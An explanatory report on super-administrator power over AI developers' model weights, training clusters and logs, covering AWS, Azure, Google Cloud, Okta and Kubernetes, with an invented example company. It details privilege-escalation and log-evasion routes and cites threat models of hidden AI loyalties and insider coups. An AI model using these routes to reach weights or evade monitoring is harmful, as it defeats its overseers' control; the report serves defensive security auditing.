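# Super-administrator accounts at AI developers: who can grant any permission, and whether anyone must

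## What a super-administrator is and what the role controls at an AI developer

A super-administrator is an account or role that can grant any permission in a computer system, including to itself. Most shared systems have at least one. On a Unix machine, it is the root user. In Microsoft's Entra, which handles staff sign-in for companies, it is the Global Administrator. In Kubernetes, which assigns programs to machines in a large group, it is the cluster-admin role. Companies use these accounts to set up systems, add and remove staff, and repair what breaks. At an AI developer, they also control access to the trained models, the machines that train them, and the records of what staff did with both.

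### Signing in, permissions and records

A person who opens a file on a company system passes two checks, authentication and authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a person, or other outside agent, who makes a request. Authorization determines what that person may do. A thief with a stolen password gets past authentication by posing as someone else, but a super-administrator can sign in under their own name and then change what people are authorized to do. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

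Companies usually define roles, which are named bundles of permissions, and assign people to them instead of granting permissions to each person separately. In Kubernetes, a role's rules can only add permissions because there is no "deny" rule, so a person's access is the sum of what all their roles allow. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, a role has no lasting password, and AWS issues temporary credentials to whoever takes on the role.

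Large companies also centralize sign-in through an identity provider, which checks who a user is and confirms it to every other system. It does this by issuing tokens, which are signed, usually short-lived credentials that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. When a researcher wants to open a dataset, she types a password and touches a security key, and the identity provider issues a token that carries her name and the groups she belongs to. The cloud accepts the token and gives her temporary credentials for a role that matches one of those groups. It then checks that the role includes permission to read the dataset, opens the file, and logs the account, the action and the time. The log records actions but doesn't prevent them. If it is intact, someone can use it later to find out what an account did, but it can't confirm that the account's owner was the one using it.

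### Permissions held and permissions within reach

A system's policy is the set of rules that determine which roles exist, what each role allows, and who has it. The policy is stored as records in the system, and certain accounts have permission to edit those records. A super-administrator is an account that can change the system-wide policy governing its own permissions. A team leader who can add herself to one shared folder is not a super-administrator, because the rule she can change applies only to that folder.

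Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard way to test for this power. They showed that answering the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" requires checking whether O'Hara is on the file's access list, whether O'Hara may change that list, whether O'Hara may change the rule about who may change it, and so on upward. In what they called hierarchical control, another authorization governs the record of each authorization, so the rules form a tree and the checking stops at the top. Whoever is at the top has no rule above them that someone else controls.

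The permissions an account has now can differ from those it can reach through a series of steps, each of which the policy allows when the account takes it. For an ordinary employee, the company intends the two sets to be the same. A super-administrator can reach every permission in the system, however few it has now. For example, an account whose only permission is to assign roles to users cannot read any files, and an auditor who exports the list of everyone able to read the model weights will not find it there. But its holder can assign it the right role, read the weights, and then remove the role. If the auditor exports the list again after that, it will be identical to the first.

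Kubernetes generally prevents users from creating a role that contains more rights than they have themselves. *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, from the Kubernetes project, lists the permissions that get around this rule. One allows a user to create roles beyond their own rights, another to assign such roles to people, and a third to act as a different user. Other permissions on the list look harmless. Permission to start a program in one section of a cluster also gives the user the access of every service account (an identity for software) in that section, because the program can run as any of them. Another permission appears to be read-only but allows its holder to run commands inside other people's programs, and those commands bypass the audit log. Members of one group skip the permission checks altogether. Deleting their role assignments does not reduce their access, so a review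 that looks only at role assignments misses the most powerful people in the cluster.

No algorithm can work out R(a) for every system. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a system as a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every file, where each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the file. A fixed set of commands tests for rights in some cells and then adds or deletes rights in others. In their first example, the owner of a file can give anyone the right to read it, so owners who lack that right can give it to themselves. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system of this kind, whether a given right could ever appear in a cell that lacked it. The proof builds a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer, so that the right appears in a new cell exactly when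 the machine reaches its final state, and no general method can predict whether it will.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman noted that their result leaves room for answers about particular systems, and they gave an algorithm for systems in which every command makes a single change. (In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in one of the proofs about those systems.) Tools now search real cloud policies for multi-step routes. The tool in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) finds such routes across tens of AWS accounts with hundreds of resources in under a minute. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) works through a simulated organization with 250 users, 45 roles and 180 storage buckets, in which a developer should reach only development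 storage but can get further access through a role that inherits from another by mistake. A company can use this kind of analysis to find and close such paths.

The analysis leaves out super-administrators. Harrison and colleagues advised that, before asking whether a system is safe, one should delete from the table every "reliable" user who could pass the right on but whom the owner trusts not to. Otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe". In their model of Unix, they set the super-user aside in a footnote. This type of analysis can show that none of the remaining users has a path to the weights, but it gives no results about the users who were deleted.

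### From the Unix root user to cloud accounts

Unix had such a user from early on. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) describes one user identity that the system exempts from the usual limits on file access so that, for example, a program can back up and restore the whole file system. In *On the Security of UNIX*, Ritchie (1977) wrote that the super-user can read any file and change any file's owner and protection settings, and he called the notion of such a user "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish on any protection scheme".

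Ritchie pointed out that anyone who encrypts a file on a shared machine is trusting the administrator not to install a version of the encryption program that saves every password typed into it. Whoever controls the software that people run therefore also controls data that file permissions, and even encryption, seem to protect.

Root on a 1970s machine controlled only that machine. A new AWS account also starts with one identity, called the root user, that has complete access to everything in the account. Its holder signs in with the email address and password used to create the account. Companies with many accounts group them into a cloud organization. The account that created the organization is the management account, and the others are member accounts. Each account starts with its own root user, but customers can restrict the root users of member accounts or remove their credentials.

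This power has also spread across several layers of software. The identity provider, the cloud organization and the cluster manager each have their own top role, and whoever holds the top role in one layer often controls who gets into the next. Microsoft advises customers to treat any system that can manage or broker access to privileged roles as part of the control plane, the set of systems that govern all the others, and to protect it accordingly. A list of people with this power should therefore include the engineer who maintains the tool that assigns roles, as well as those with "administrator" in their job title.

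### What the power reaches at an AI developer

The most valuable thing a super-administrator can reach is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in ordinary but very large files. Anyone who can read these files can copy the model and, with enough computing power, run it somewhere else, outside the company's filters and logs. A person with permission to overwrite them can replace the model the company tested with a different one.

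Training jobs are programs that run on large numbers of specialised chips, and a cluster manager such as Kubernetes starts and stops them. An administrator of the cluster can launch a job, halt one, or change the code and data it uses. Even a small job can do harm, because fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model, can change how the model behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that technical staff fine-tune models all the time as part of their research, which makes a harmful run hard to tell from ordinary ones.

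Developers also keep versions of their models that don't refuse requests. Forethought calls these "helpful-only" models and reports that employees have access to them, while the public gets more restricted versions some months later. A permission setting determines which employees can use them, and a super-administrator can edit that setting.

Permissions also control access to the company's own monitoring: the software that flags suspicious requests to a model, the alerts that go to the security team, and the records of who used which model and for what. A super-administrator whose permissions cover these systems can copy the weights and also affect whether anyone finds out.

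Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power: a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with loyalties that nobody else can detect, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. It considers insiders the most significant security threat at AI companies, above all senior executives who have, or could demand, permission to use models without guardrails or to plant a hidden loyalty. A chief executive might ask for unmonitored access on grounds of productivity or legal liability, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders. Access to unrestricted models would be logged and require approval by several people, and a digital fingerprint of the weights, taken right after training and kept in several places, would expose later tampering. The coup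 scenarios assume AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards. The concern about access doesn't depend on advanced AI. An executive without an administrator account can still have the power of one if the account holder does what the executive asks.

### An example company

This report uses an invented AI developer, called the example company, to illustrate these ideas. It runs on one cloud provider that works like AWS. It has been fairly careful, keeping its weights, training cluster and logs in three separate cloud accounts so that an outsider who breaks into one does not automatically get into the others. All three accounts belong to one cloud organization, with a management account on top. Every employee signs in through one identity provider, which has four super-administrators, in line with Microsoft's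 advice to have fewer than five Global Administrators.

| Part of the company | Where it sits | Who stands directly above it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A storage bucket in the first cloud account | Administrators of that account, then the management account |
| Training cluster | The second cloud account | Cluster administrators, then the management account |
| Logs | The third cloud account | Administrators of that account, then the management account |
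| Staff sign-in | The identity provider | Four super-administrators |
| Root user of the management account | The top of the cloud organization | Whoever has its credentials or can recover them |
| Recovery email for that root user | A mailbox at the company's own domain | Whoever runs the company's mail and its domain |
| The domain name | A registrar, the firm that keeps the registration | One IT manager, who has the login |

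Suppose an auditor exports the list of accounts that can read the weights bucket. It contains some research engineers and the service account that the training jobs use to save their results. It omits the four identity administrators, though any of them could get access by joining the research engineers' group. They control who is in each group in the identity provider, and the cloud assigns roles by group, so the access would begin at their next sign-in. The list also omits the cluster administrators, who could read the weights by starting a program that runs as the training jobs' service account.

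O'Hara's question also applies to the IT manager, even though the IT manager has no role in the cloud. AWS lets a customer reset a lost root password through the root user's email inbox, and anyone with the registrar login can change where mail for the company's domain goes. AWS also requires a second factor for root users, and it advises that no one person should have access to both the inbox and the phone number used for recovery. Whether the IT manager can gain root access at the example company therefore depends on who holds the phone.

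## Cloud organization root users and management accounts

On Amazon Web Services, a person can have broad power as the root user of an account, through an administrator role in that account, or through the organization's management account. The limits on each differ. A company can write a rule that stops every administrator and root user in its member accounts from deleting a file, but that rule has no effect on anyone in the management account.

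### Root users, administrator roles and the management account

An AWS account comes with a root user, while the customer sets up an administrator role later by attaching a policy that allows every action on every resource. The two can do nearly the same things, but AWS reserves a few tasks for the root user, including several repairs. If an account's only administrator accidentally revokes their own permissions, the root user can sign in and restore them. The root user can also delete a storage bucket's access policy if that policy locks out everybody, including its author.

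The management account has its own root user and roles, and its administrators also have power over the member accounts. They can create and close member accounts, change the email addresses of their root users, and carry out some of the root-only repairs in them. Many member accounts also contain the role OrganizationAccountAccessRole, which people in the management account can use to act as administrators there. An administrator of the management account therefore outranks a member account's root user, whose password the company may have deleted.

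Securosis' *Give Your Account a Security Blanket with SCPs*, a lesson for new cloud administrators, points out that "root" on AWS also means the top of the tree in which a company arranges its accounts. Nobody can sign in to that root.

### Service control policies

Companies use the tree to set limits on many accounts at once. They sort accounts into groups called organizational units and attach service control policies to an account, to a unit or to the top of the tree. A service control policy sets the maximum permissions for users and roles in the accounts below it but grants none. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, a user with no permissions of their own can do nothing, even if the service control policies allow every action. Neither a user with full administrator permissions nor a member account's root user can take an action that a policy blocks at any level above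 the account.

An action needs an explicit "allow" at every level from the top of the tree down to the account. When a customer turns the feature on, AWS attaches a policy that allows everything at each level, and most customers then add denials. The Securosis lesson describes how its author once tried denials without a policy allowing everything else, and everything in the test accounts stopped working at once.

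The evaluation rule is short. Let I be the set of actions that a person's own policies allow, S the set that the service control policies allow, and E the set of actions the person can actually take. For a request to a resource that has no access policy of its own:

- In a member account, E = I ∩ S, the actions that are in both sets.
- In the management account, E = I.

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* states that an explicit denial in either an identity-based policy or a service control policy overrides any permission. A root user has permission to take every action in its account, so a member account's root user can do whatever the service control policies allow, with a few exceptions. Service control policies do not limit the management account's root user.

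Securosis uses the rule to block root users in member accounts. Its sample policy denies them every action, so a thief who took over a root user's email could reset the password and sign in but do nothing else. If the company needs that root user, it moves the account to a unit without the policy.

### The same request from two accounts

Suppose the example company attaches a policy at the top of its tree that forbids anyone to delete its logs, which are in a storage bucket in the third cloud account. The company has set the bucket's own access policy to admit administrators of the log account and the management account, since both teams have a say in how long to keep records. Someone then asks to delete last month's logs.

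| Who makes the request | Own permissions | Service control policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the log account | Allow | Denies | Refused |
| Root user of the log account | Allow | Denies | Refused |
| Administrator of the management account | Allow | Does not apply | Logs deleted |
| The same administrator, using a role in the log account | Allow | Denies | Refused |

The last two rows describe the same person. AWS denies her request when she uses a role in the log account, because the policy applies to every role in that account, no matter who uses it.

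The company could also block her direct request by removing the management account from the bucket's access policy, or by adding a resource control policy, which limits what anyone inside or outside a member account can do to that account's resources. But as AWS's *Org Management account* describes, the company sets these organization-wide policies from the management account. An administrator there with permission to edit them can detach them. She can also switch off service control policies for the whole organization, which detaches all of them, and switching the feature back on does not reattach them.

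The exemption therefore matters less than it first seems. If AWS abolished it, an administrator of the management account could still remove the rule and then delete the logs. This would take an extra step and leave an extra entry in the records, but she would not need anyone's permission.

### Delegated administrators and the listed exceptions

From the management account, a company can designate a member account as the delegated administrator for a particular service. Staff in that member account can then run the service for the whole organization without needing access to the management account. Service control policies still apply to them, because only users in the management account are exempt.

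AWS recommends delegating administration of IAM Identity Center, its service for giving staff access to cloud accounts. However, only the management account can manage the permission sets used in the management account itself. Without that restriction, a delegate could give herself a role there and escape the permission limits that apply to other accounts.

Delegates can still close other member accounts, change root users' email addresses and make repairs otherwise reserved for root users, depending on which permissions the company gives them. If the company also lets a member account edit the service control policies, people in that account can raise the limit on their own permissions and should be counted as super-administrators.

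AWS lists the tasks that service control policies can't restrict. Two of the entries are broad:

- any action by the management account
- any action through a service-linked role, which is a role that one of AWS's own services uses to work inside a customer's account

The rest are narrow, and include signing up for a support plan as the root user, setting some internet address records, using one function for distributing private content, and performing tasks on a few older services such as Mechanical Turk.

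A gap that matters more for model weights is that service control policies cover only users and roles in the organization's accounts. If a bucket's access policy admits someone from an outside account, the company's service control policies do not apply to that person. The example company would need a resource control policy on the weights bucket, or a service control policy that stops staff in the account from changing the bucket's access policy.

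### Permission boundaries as a partial remedy

AWS permission boundaries, unlike service control policies, also work in the management account. An administrator attaches a permission boundary to a single user or role to limit its permissions. Like a service control policy, the boundary grants nothing. If B is the set of actions the boundary allows, a person in the management account can take the actions in I ∩ B, and a person in a member account can take those in I ∩ B ∩ S.

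AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives an example in which an administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create user accounts. Zhang's boundary lets him create a user only if he attaches a boundary that María wrote. It also stops him from editing that boundary, removing anyone's boundary, or resetting María's password. When Zhang forgets to attach the boundary to a new user, AWS blocks the request.

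The example also shows two weaknesses. Zhang has no access to the company's storage, but he can create a user who does, so AWS notes that María is in effect trusting him with the storage too. A boundary also does not always block an action it leaves out. If a stored password has its own access policy that names the new user, that user can read the password even though the user's boundary does not mention stored passwords. María has to deny an action explicitly to be sure it is blocked.

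*Implementing Security Invariants in an AWS Management Account* (Farris, 2024) applies the idea to every user and role in a management account. A single boundary of about 300 lines allows only the cloud administration team to change the audit log's settings, close accounts or enter member accounts through OrganizationAccountAccessRole. The team shares some other powers, such as editing service control policies, with approved automated tools. A small program attaches the boundary to each new user and role, but Farris warns that a determined attacker could act after a role is created and before the boundary is attached. The company could instead refuse to create any role without the boundary, as María does, but then it would have to update every script that creates roles. The program also can't attach boundaries to the roles that IAM Identity Center manages, so the company has to build the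 limits into those separately.

Someone has to be able to remove the boundaries, if only to correct a mistake in them. Farris's design gives that power to the cloud administrators' role, which the boundary exempts, and to the role the program runs under. Anyone who can change the program's code can use its role, so they can remove boundaries too. Boundaries also can't be applied to the root user of the management account, because AWS supports them only for users and roles that the customer has created.

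Suppose nine people at the example company have administrator roles in the management account: two cloud administrators, three people from finance, and four engineers who run an old service there. Any of them can remove the rule that protects the logs unless the company uses boundaries, which limit that ability to the two cloud administrators, anyone who maintains the program, and anyone who can sign in as root. If one of the engineers maintains the program, that leaves three people plus the holders of the root credentials. This reduces the risk from stolen passwords and careless mistakes, but not from a dishonest cloud administrator.

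Neither kind of ceiling applies to the management account's root user, so the company has to rely on controlling who can sign in as that user. AWS suggests giving the password to one group of administrators and the second factor to another.

### Keeping the management account empty

AWS's *Best practices for the management account* tells customers to use the account only for tasks that no other account can do, store their resources in other accounts, and give access only to people who need to change the organization itself. The main reason is that service control policies don't apply to the management account, so they can't restrict a program running there or anyone who takes over that program. AWS also advises a monthly or quarterly review of who has the root user's email, password, second factor and phone number.

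Farris objects that this advice comes too late for many companies. AWS let customers create an organization from an account that was already running their software, and that account became the management account. Farris calls this a failure by AWS. Moving the software out can be slow, and companies can use boundaries until the move is finished.

AWS organizations that customers create through its website after July 10, 2026 start with a service control policy that stops member accounts from leaving the organization or closing themselves. An account that leaves is no longer subject to the organization's limits on its permissions. Customers with older organizations have to add the policy themselves.

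In 2026 AWS also began offering a limited number of customers a setup in which AWS, rather than the customer, writes and edits the service control policies. One policy in AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* forbids the customer's users to remove boundaries from certain roles, but exempts one role that AWS manages. The customer can take back control of the policies at any time by activating "advanced features", which gives them "complete control" of the organization and can't be undone. An AI developer is unlikely to start with this setup, because AWS steers customers who need fine-grained control over permissions away from it.

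### Google Cloud's organization roles

Google Cloud also arranges a company's resources in a tree, with an organization at the top, then folders, then projects. Software doesn't run in the organization itself, so Google has no direct counterpart to the management account. A deny policy attached to the organization covers every folder and project beneath it. Google checks deny policies first, so a denial holds regardless of a person's roles.

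In Google Cloud, the Organization Administrator role governs the resource hierarchy. The role includes few permissions, and a new holder can't create a project. But it does include permission to change the access policy of the organization and everything in it, and Google Cloud's *Access control for organization resources with IAM* warns that this permission lets its holder grant all other permissions.

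If the example company used Google Cloud and attached a deny policy against deleting logs, an Organization Administrator who tried to delete them would fail. She could then assign herself the Deny Admin role, which can delete deny policies according to Google Cloud's *Deny access to resources*, delete the policy, and try again. As on AWS, the rule holds only until someone with authority over it removes it. Google Cloud's *Super administrator account best practices* recommends an alert whenever anyone changes an access policy, so the security team would learn that she had given herself the role.

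The super administrator, a role in a different product, ranks above the Organization Administrator. Every Google Cloud organization of this kind belongs to an account in Google Workspace, the company's email and documents service, or in Cloud Identity, which handles only sign-in. That account's super administrators are the first people who can enter the organization, and the one who creates it automatically becomes an Organization Administrator. Google advises companies to give the Organization Administrator role to someone else, keep super administrators out of the group that holds it, and use super administrator accounts rarely.

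That separation makes mistakes less likely, and it suits companies where different departments run email and cloud. A super administrator can still get into the cloud, because she can assign the Organization Administrator role to anyone, including herself. Microsoft's Azure has a similar link between its sign-in service and its cloud. If the example company moved to Google Cloud, an auditor checking who could reach the weights would have to start with the people who run the company's email.

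## Administrators of identity providers and computing clusters

Clouds and clusters at a large company usually take a person's name and groups from the identity provider's token, then apply their own rules to decide what that person can access. An administrator of the identity provider may lack permission to edit those rules, but she controls the information they depend on. She can add herself to a group, or replace a colleague's password and authenticator (the security key, phone app or other device used as a second factor) and sign in as the colleague. Either way, the cloud or cluster receives a genuine token and grants whatever access its rules allow.

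Microsoft also gives the top administrators of its sign-in service a direct way into its cloud.

### From Global Administrator to control of Azure

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, divides a company's resources into subscriptions, which are roughly equivalent to AWS accounts, and sorts subscriptions into management groups. All of them rely on the company's Entra tenant, its own instance of Microsoft's sign-in service. According to Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups*, Entra and Azure have separate roles, and a role in one grants no access to the other. A Global Administrator in Entra may therefore be unable to open any storage account in Azure.

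She can change this without anyone else's help:

1. She turns on a setting in Entra called "Access management for Azure resources". Only Global Administrators can use it, and it affects only the person who turns it on.
2. Azure makes her a User Access Administrator at the root scope, a level above every management group and subscription. Everything below inherits the assignment.
3. She can now see all the company's Azure resources and assign any role on any subscription to anyone, including herself.
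4. She assigns herself a role that includes the access she wants, such as Owner of the subscription that holds the data.

The last step is necessary because the User Access Administrator role doesn't itself include permission to read stored data. Journey of the Geek's *The “Real” Root Management Group* reproduces the role's definition, which covers viewing resources, managing permissions and contacting support.

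Turning off the setting removes the role, which otherwise remains even after the person stops being a Global Administrator. If a company makes someone a Global Administrator for one afternoon and she elevates her access, she keeps control of Azure permissions afterward. Microsoft tells customers to turn off the setting before they deactivate the Global Administrator role.

Microsoft provides elevation mainly for recovery. If the only person with access to a subscription leaves the company, a Global Administrator can use it to regain access. Microsoft says administrators can also use it to give an auditing or invoicing program access to every subscription. Journey of the Geek, a blog about Azure, adds that a new customer needs elevation to set up its management groups, because nobody has permissions at the top of the hierarchy yet. ADSecurity's *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited*, whose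 author published an article about the risks in early 2020, describes the feature as an emergency option that exists "by design". Microsoft has since made the feature more visible but has kept it.

### What elevation leaves in the logs

For years, Azure recorded elevation only in its Directory Activity log, which is separate from the activity logs that most security teams monitor. *Azure's Apex Permissions*, by the security company Permiso, explains that at first only Global Administrators could view that log. Azure also had no built-in way to export it, so a company that wanted alerts had to write its own code to fetch the entries.

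In early 2025, Microsoft began copying elevation events into Entra's audit log, at first as a preview. Companies can search and export that log more easily and connect it to their alerts. Microsoft also added a banner in Azure that shows how many users have elevated access. Permiso notes that only Global Administrators and people with a role at the root scope can see the banner, so other security staff still have to rely on the logs.

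The audit log records elevation but not everything an elevated user does next. She can give another person, or a program, a role at the root scope, and as of March 2025 that assignment appeared only in the older log. A reader of Journey of the Geek pointed out that she could also make herself Owner at the root scope and then give up the User Access Administrator role. The audit log would show the elevation starting and ending, but not that she was still Owner. The reader recommends monitoring every role assignment at the root scope, which would catch both cases, but only after the fact. Permiso says that companies can't prevent elevation with Azure Policy, the tool they use to enforce rules on their resources.

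### A case from 2025

Outside attackers have used this route. Microsoft's *Storm-0501’s evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an extortion group that broke into a large company with several Entra tenants. In the first tenant, the group tried to sign in as several privileged users, but the second-factor requirement and other sign-in conditions blocked it. In the second, it found a Global Administrator account that belonged to software and had no second factor. Entra copied that account's password from an older directory on the company's own servers, which the group already controlled. The attackers reset the password there and registered their own second factor.

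Once the attackers had signed in as a Global Administrator, they only had to elevate their access to enter Azure. They made themselves Owner of all the subscriptions, copied the company's data and began deleting the originals and backups. Locks and immutability policies, which stop people from changing or deleting stored data, blocked some deletions. The attackers removed many of these protections, but some immutability policies stayed in place. They then tried to encrypt the remaining data and delete the key, but Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default.

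A dishonest Global Administrator would start with the access that this group had to steal. The identity provider may also depend on another system. In this case, anyone who could reset passwords in the older directory could become a Global Administrator, even though Entra's list of administrators didn't include them. Microsoft advises keeping Global Administrator accounts entirely in the cloud, with no ties to a directory on the company's own servers.

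### Resetting other people's authenticators

Okta sells an identity provider that companies use with many clouds. Its super administrators can perform every administrative task. Okta's *Standard administrator roles and permissions* lists three lower roles that can also reset passwords and authenticators: organization administrators for the whole company, and group and help desk administrators for the groups they manage. Only super administrators can do some other tasks, such as appointing administrators and managing log streaming, which sends Okta's logs to other systems.

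Similarly, in Google Workspace, help desk administrators can reset ordinary users' passwords, but only super administrators can reset those of other administrators, according to Google's *Prebuilt administrator roles*. An administrator with permission to manage users can also generate backup codes for an ordinary user who has lost a second factor, but only a super administrator can generate them for another administrator, according to Google's *Recover an account protected by 2-Step Verification*. Administrators can also add or remove a user's security keys, and Google logs each removal.

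These limits protect people who have an administrator role in the identity provider. A research engineer who can read model weights, or a cloud administrator who can close accounts, may have no such role. Okta or Google then treats them as ordinary users, and help desk staff may be able to reset their credentials. If the reset shows a temporary password on the help desk's screen, staff could use it to sign in as one of them. Sending a reset link to the user's own phone is much safer.

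Okta and Google both require customers to keep at least one super administrator. Okta's *Super administrators* states that a customer can't revoke the role from the last person to whom it was individually assigned. Google recommends having at least two, so that if one forgets her password, the other can reset it. This also lets each take over the other's account.

### Roles and bindings in Kubernetes

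Kubernetes identifies people by the names and groups that the sign-in system supplies. Administrators use bindings to give roles to users, groups or service accounts. A binding can cover the whole cluster or one namespace, a section that a single team might use. If a binding gives a role to the group "training-admins", anyone the identity provider places in that group gets the role, without any change in Kubernetes.

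According to the Kubernetes documentation, a new user with the same name as a deleted one inherits any permissions that the cluster still assigns to that name. When an employee leaves, a company therefore has to remove the bindings that assign those permissions as well as the employee's account.

Kubernetes also limits what people can grant. Let H be the set of permissions a user has, and N the set of permissions in a role that she wants to create, change or give to someone. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* (RBAC stands for role-based access control) sets out the rule:

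- If N ⊆ H, meaning that she already has every permission in the role, Kubernetes accepts the request.
- Otherwise, Kubernetes refuses it unless she has a special permission: "escalate" to create or change the role, or "bind" to give it to someone.

She must have the permissions in H at the same scope as the grant, so full control of one namespace doesn't let her create a role for the whole cluster. If none of ten engineers can delete the cluster's machines and none has a special permission, no sequence of grants among them can let any of them delete the machines, because each engineer can grant only permissions they already have. The rule covers only grants, so it doesn't close the route through service accounts described earlier.

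A company can use the "bind" permission to let a team leader assign certain named roles in her team's namespace without having those roles herself. "Escalate" is riskier, because its holder can add permissions to a role she already has. "Impersonate" lets a user act as someone else. Tenable's *5.1.8 Limit use of the Bind, Impersonate and Escalate permissions* notes that in one standard type of installation, two identities can use "escalate" by default: a group called system:masters and a service account for a Kubernetes component that combines roles. An audit should therefore cover anyone who can run a program as that service account.

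### The system:masters group

The rule that users can grant only permissions they already have can't apply to the first user of a new cluster, who needs to grant permissions she hasn't been given. Kubernetes handles this with a credential that belongs to the system:masters group. A default binding gives that group the cluster-admin role, which allows any action on any resource.

A person can also have cluster-admin through a binding, without being in system:masters. Another administrator can then remove that power by deleting the binding, and the binding can also limit her to one namespace. Neither method restricts members of system:masters, who skip role checks. If the company uses an outside service to approve or refuse requests, Kubernetes doesn't send that service the group's requests.

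To remove someone's power, the company has to remove them from the group or disable the credential that carries their membership. The Kubernetes documentation advises against adding users to system:masters. Kubernetes also reserves names that begin with "system:", and its documentation warns administrators to ensure that their sign-in system doesn't supply such names by accident. If an identity provider could pass the group name system:masters to a cluster unchecked, the provider's administrators could give themselves power that wouldn't appear in the cluster's role assignments.

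### Why admission rules do not bind their editors

Role checks determine whether a person may start a program. Admission rules then examine the program and can refuse it, for example if it would have direct control of the machine it runs on. An AI developer could use such a rule to require that any program with access to model weights come from an approved list. The rules apply to requests to create, change or delete something. According to the Kubernetes documentation, they cannot block requests to read, so they can't stop an administrator from viewing passwords stored in the cluster.

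Companies usually store admission rules in the cluster as objects that people with the right permissions can edit. A cluster administrator can therefore delete a rule and then run the program it prohibited. A second rule against deleting the first would not help, because Kubernetes does not apply admission rules to changes in the rules themselves. If it did, a faulty rule could prevent everyone from fixing it.

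In May 2026, Kubernetes (2026) described a new option, which became a beta feature in version 1.37 that August. A company can put admission rules in files on the disks of the API servers, the machines that receive every request to the cluster. The servers load these rules before they accept any requests, and the rules can forbid changes to the admission rules stored in the cluster. Nobody, including a cluster administrator, can edit the files through Kubernetes' own interface. To fix a faulty rule, someone has to edit the file directly.

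This moves the power to whoever can edit those files. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* explains that the servers check the files for changes and load a valid new version without a restart. Each server reads its own copy, so a company has to keep the copies identical, usually with a tool that distributes files to many machines. The people who run that tool can change the rules on every server.

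A cluster administrator might also reach the files by starting a program that can open a server's disk, if the cluster allows programs to run on those machines. The on-disk rules would have to forbid such programs. Kubernetes publishes a sample rule against programs with this kind of control, but it exempts the namespace where Kubernetes' own components run, and a cluster administrator can start programs there.

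### From sign-in to weights at the example company

Suppose one of the example company's four identity administrators decides to copy the model weights. She has no role in the cloud or the cluster, but she could still gain access in several ways.

| What she changes in the identity provider | What she can then reach | Name in the later records |
|---|---|---|
| Adds herself to the research engineers' group | The weights bucket | Her own |
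| Adds herself to the cluster administrators' group | The training cluster, and the weights through a program that runs as the training jobs' service account | Her own in the cluster, the service account's at the bucket |
| Replaces a cloud administrator's password and authenticator | The management account, and through it the weights and logs | The cloud administrator's |

The third route also weakens the permission boundaries described earlier, which let only three people and the holders of the root credentials remove the logs' protection. The two cloud administrators among those three sign in through the identity provider. Any of the four identity administrators could sign in as one of them, so seven people could remove the protection, not counting the holders of the root credentials. If the identity provider works like Okta and the company also has two organization administrators, they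 could reset the cloud administrators' credentials too, which would bring the total to nine.

The company could give the cloud administrators separate credentials that the cloud checks itself. This would close the third route, but the company would have to remember to disable those credentials when someone left. The first two routes would stay open, because research engineers and cluster administrators would still sign in through the identity provider. The company could also manage group membership in the cloud and the cluster instead of the identity provider. An identity administrator could then no longer add herself to a group, but she could still reset a research engineer's authenticator and sign in as that engineer. Identity administrators who can replace credentials on their own can read the weights as long as anyone with access to the weights signs in through their identity provider.

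## Impersonation, delegation and the minting of tokens

When an identity administrator replaces a colleague's authenticator and signs in as that colleague, the cloud logs the colleague's name. A super-administrator can obscure who caused an action in this way, or by acting through software, without deleting any log entries. To attribute the action correctly in this case, an investigator also needs the identity provider's record of the reset, which includes the administrator's name.

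### Actor and subject

A token names a subject, the user whose permissions it carries. The actor is whoever uses the token to make a request. The two are usually the same person, but they differ when, for example, a scheduling program adds a meeting to an employee's calendar. If the log records only the subject, its readers can't tell that a program made the change.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard for trading one token for another, separate two ways for A to act for B. In impersonation, A gets a token that identifies B, and the systems that receive it can't tell the two apart. In delegation, A keeps her own identity, and the token shows that she is acting for B. The standard puts A's name in a field called the "act" claim. One of its sample tokens, without the addresses and expiry time, looks like this:

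```
sub: user@example.com
act:
    sub: admin@example.com
```

The first line is the subject and the last is the actor, so a service that receives the token can log both. The field can also hold a chain of actors. If one program passes a request to a second, which passes it to a third, the token that reaches the third can name the second as the current actor, with the first nested inside. Services may use only the current actor to decide on access, so they can't refuse a request because of an earlier one. The earlier actors are included for information, which can help an investigator.

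The server that issues tokens determines whether they name an actor, so whoever configures it decides how much the logs of other systems can record. If a program submits only the user's token, the result can only be impersonation. In the draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing standards lack a consistent way to represent the actor across several common types of token, even though AI agents and other programs increasingly act for people across company boundaries.

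### Impersonation in Kubernetes

Kubernetes lets an administrator act as another user, for example to test whether a new rule blocks that user. It first checks who the administrator is and whether she may impersonate others. It then replaces her identity with the other user's and allows or denies the request as if that user had made it.

Kubernetes' *Constrained Impersonation* (2025), a design document, includes a log entry for an administrator who acts as a user called panda and tries to list the programs in a namespace. In shortened form:

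```
user: system:admin
impersonatedUser: panda
verb: list
resource: pods
result: 403 Forbidden
```

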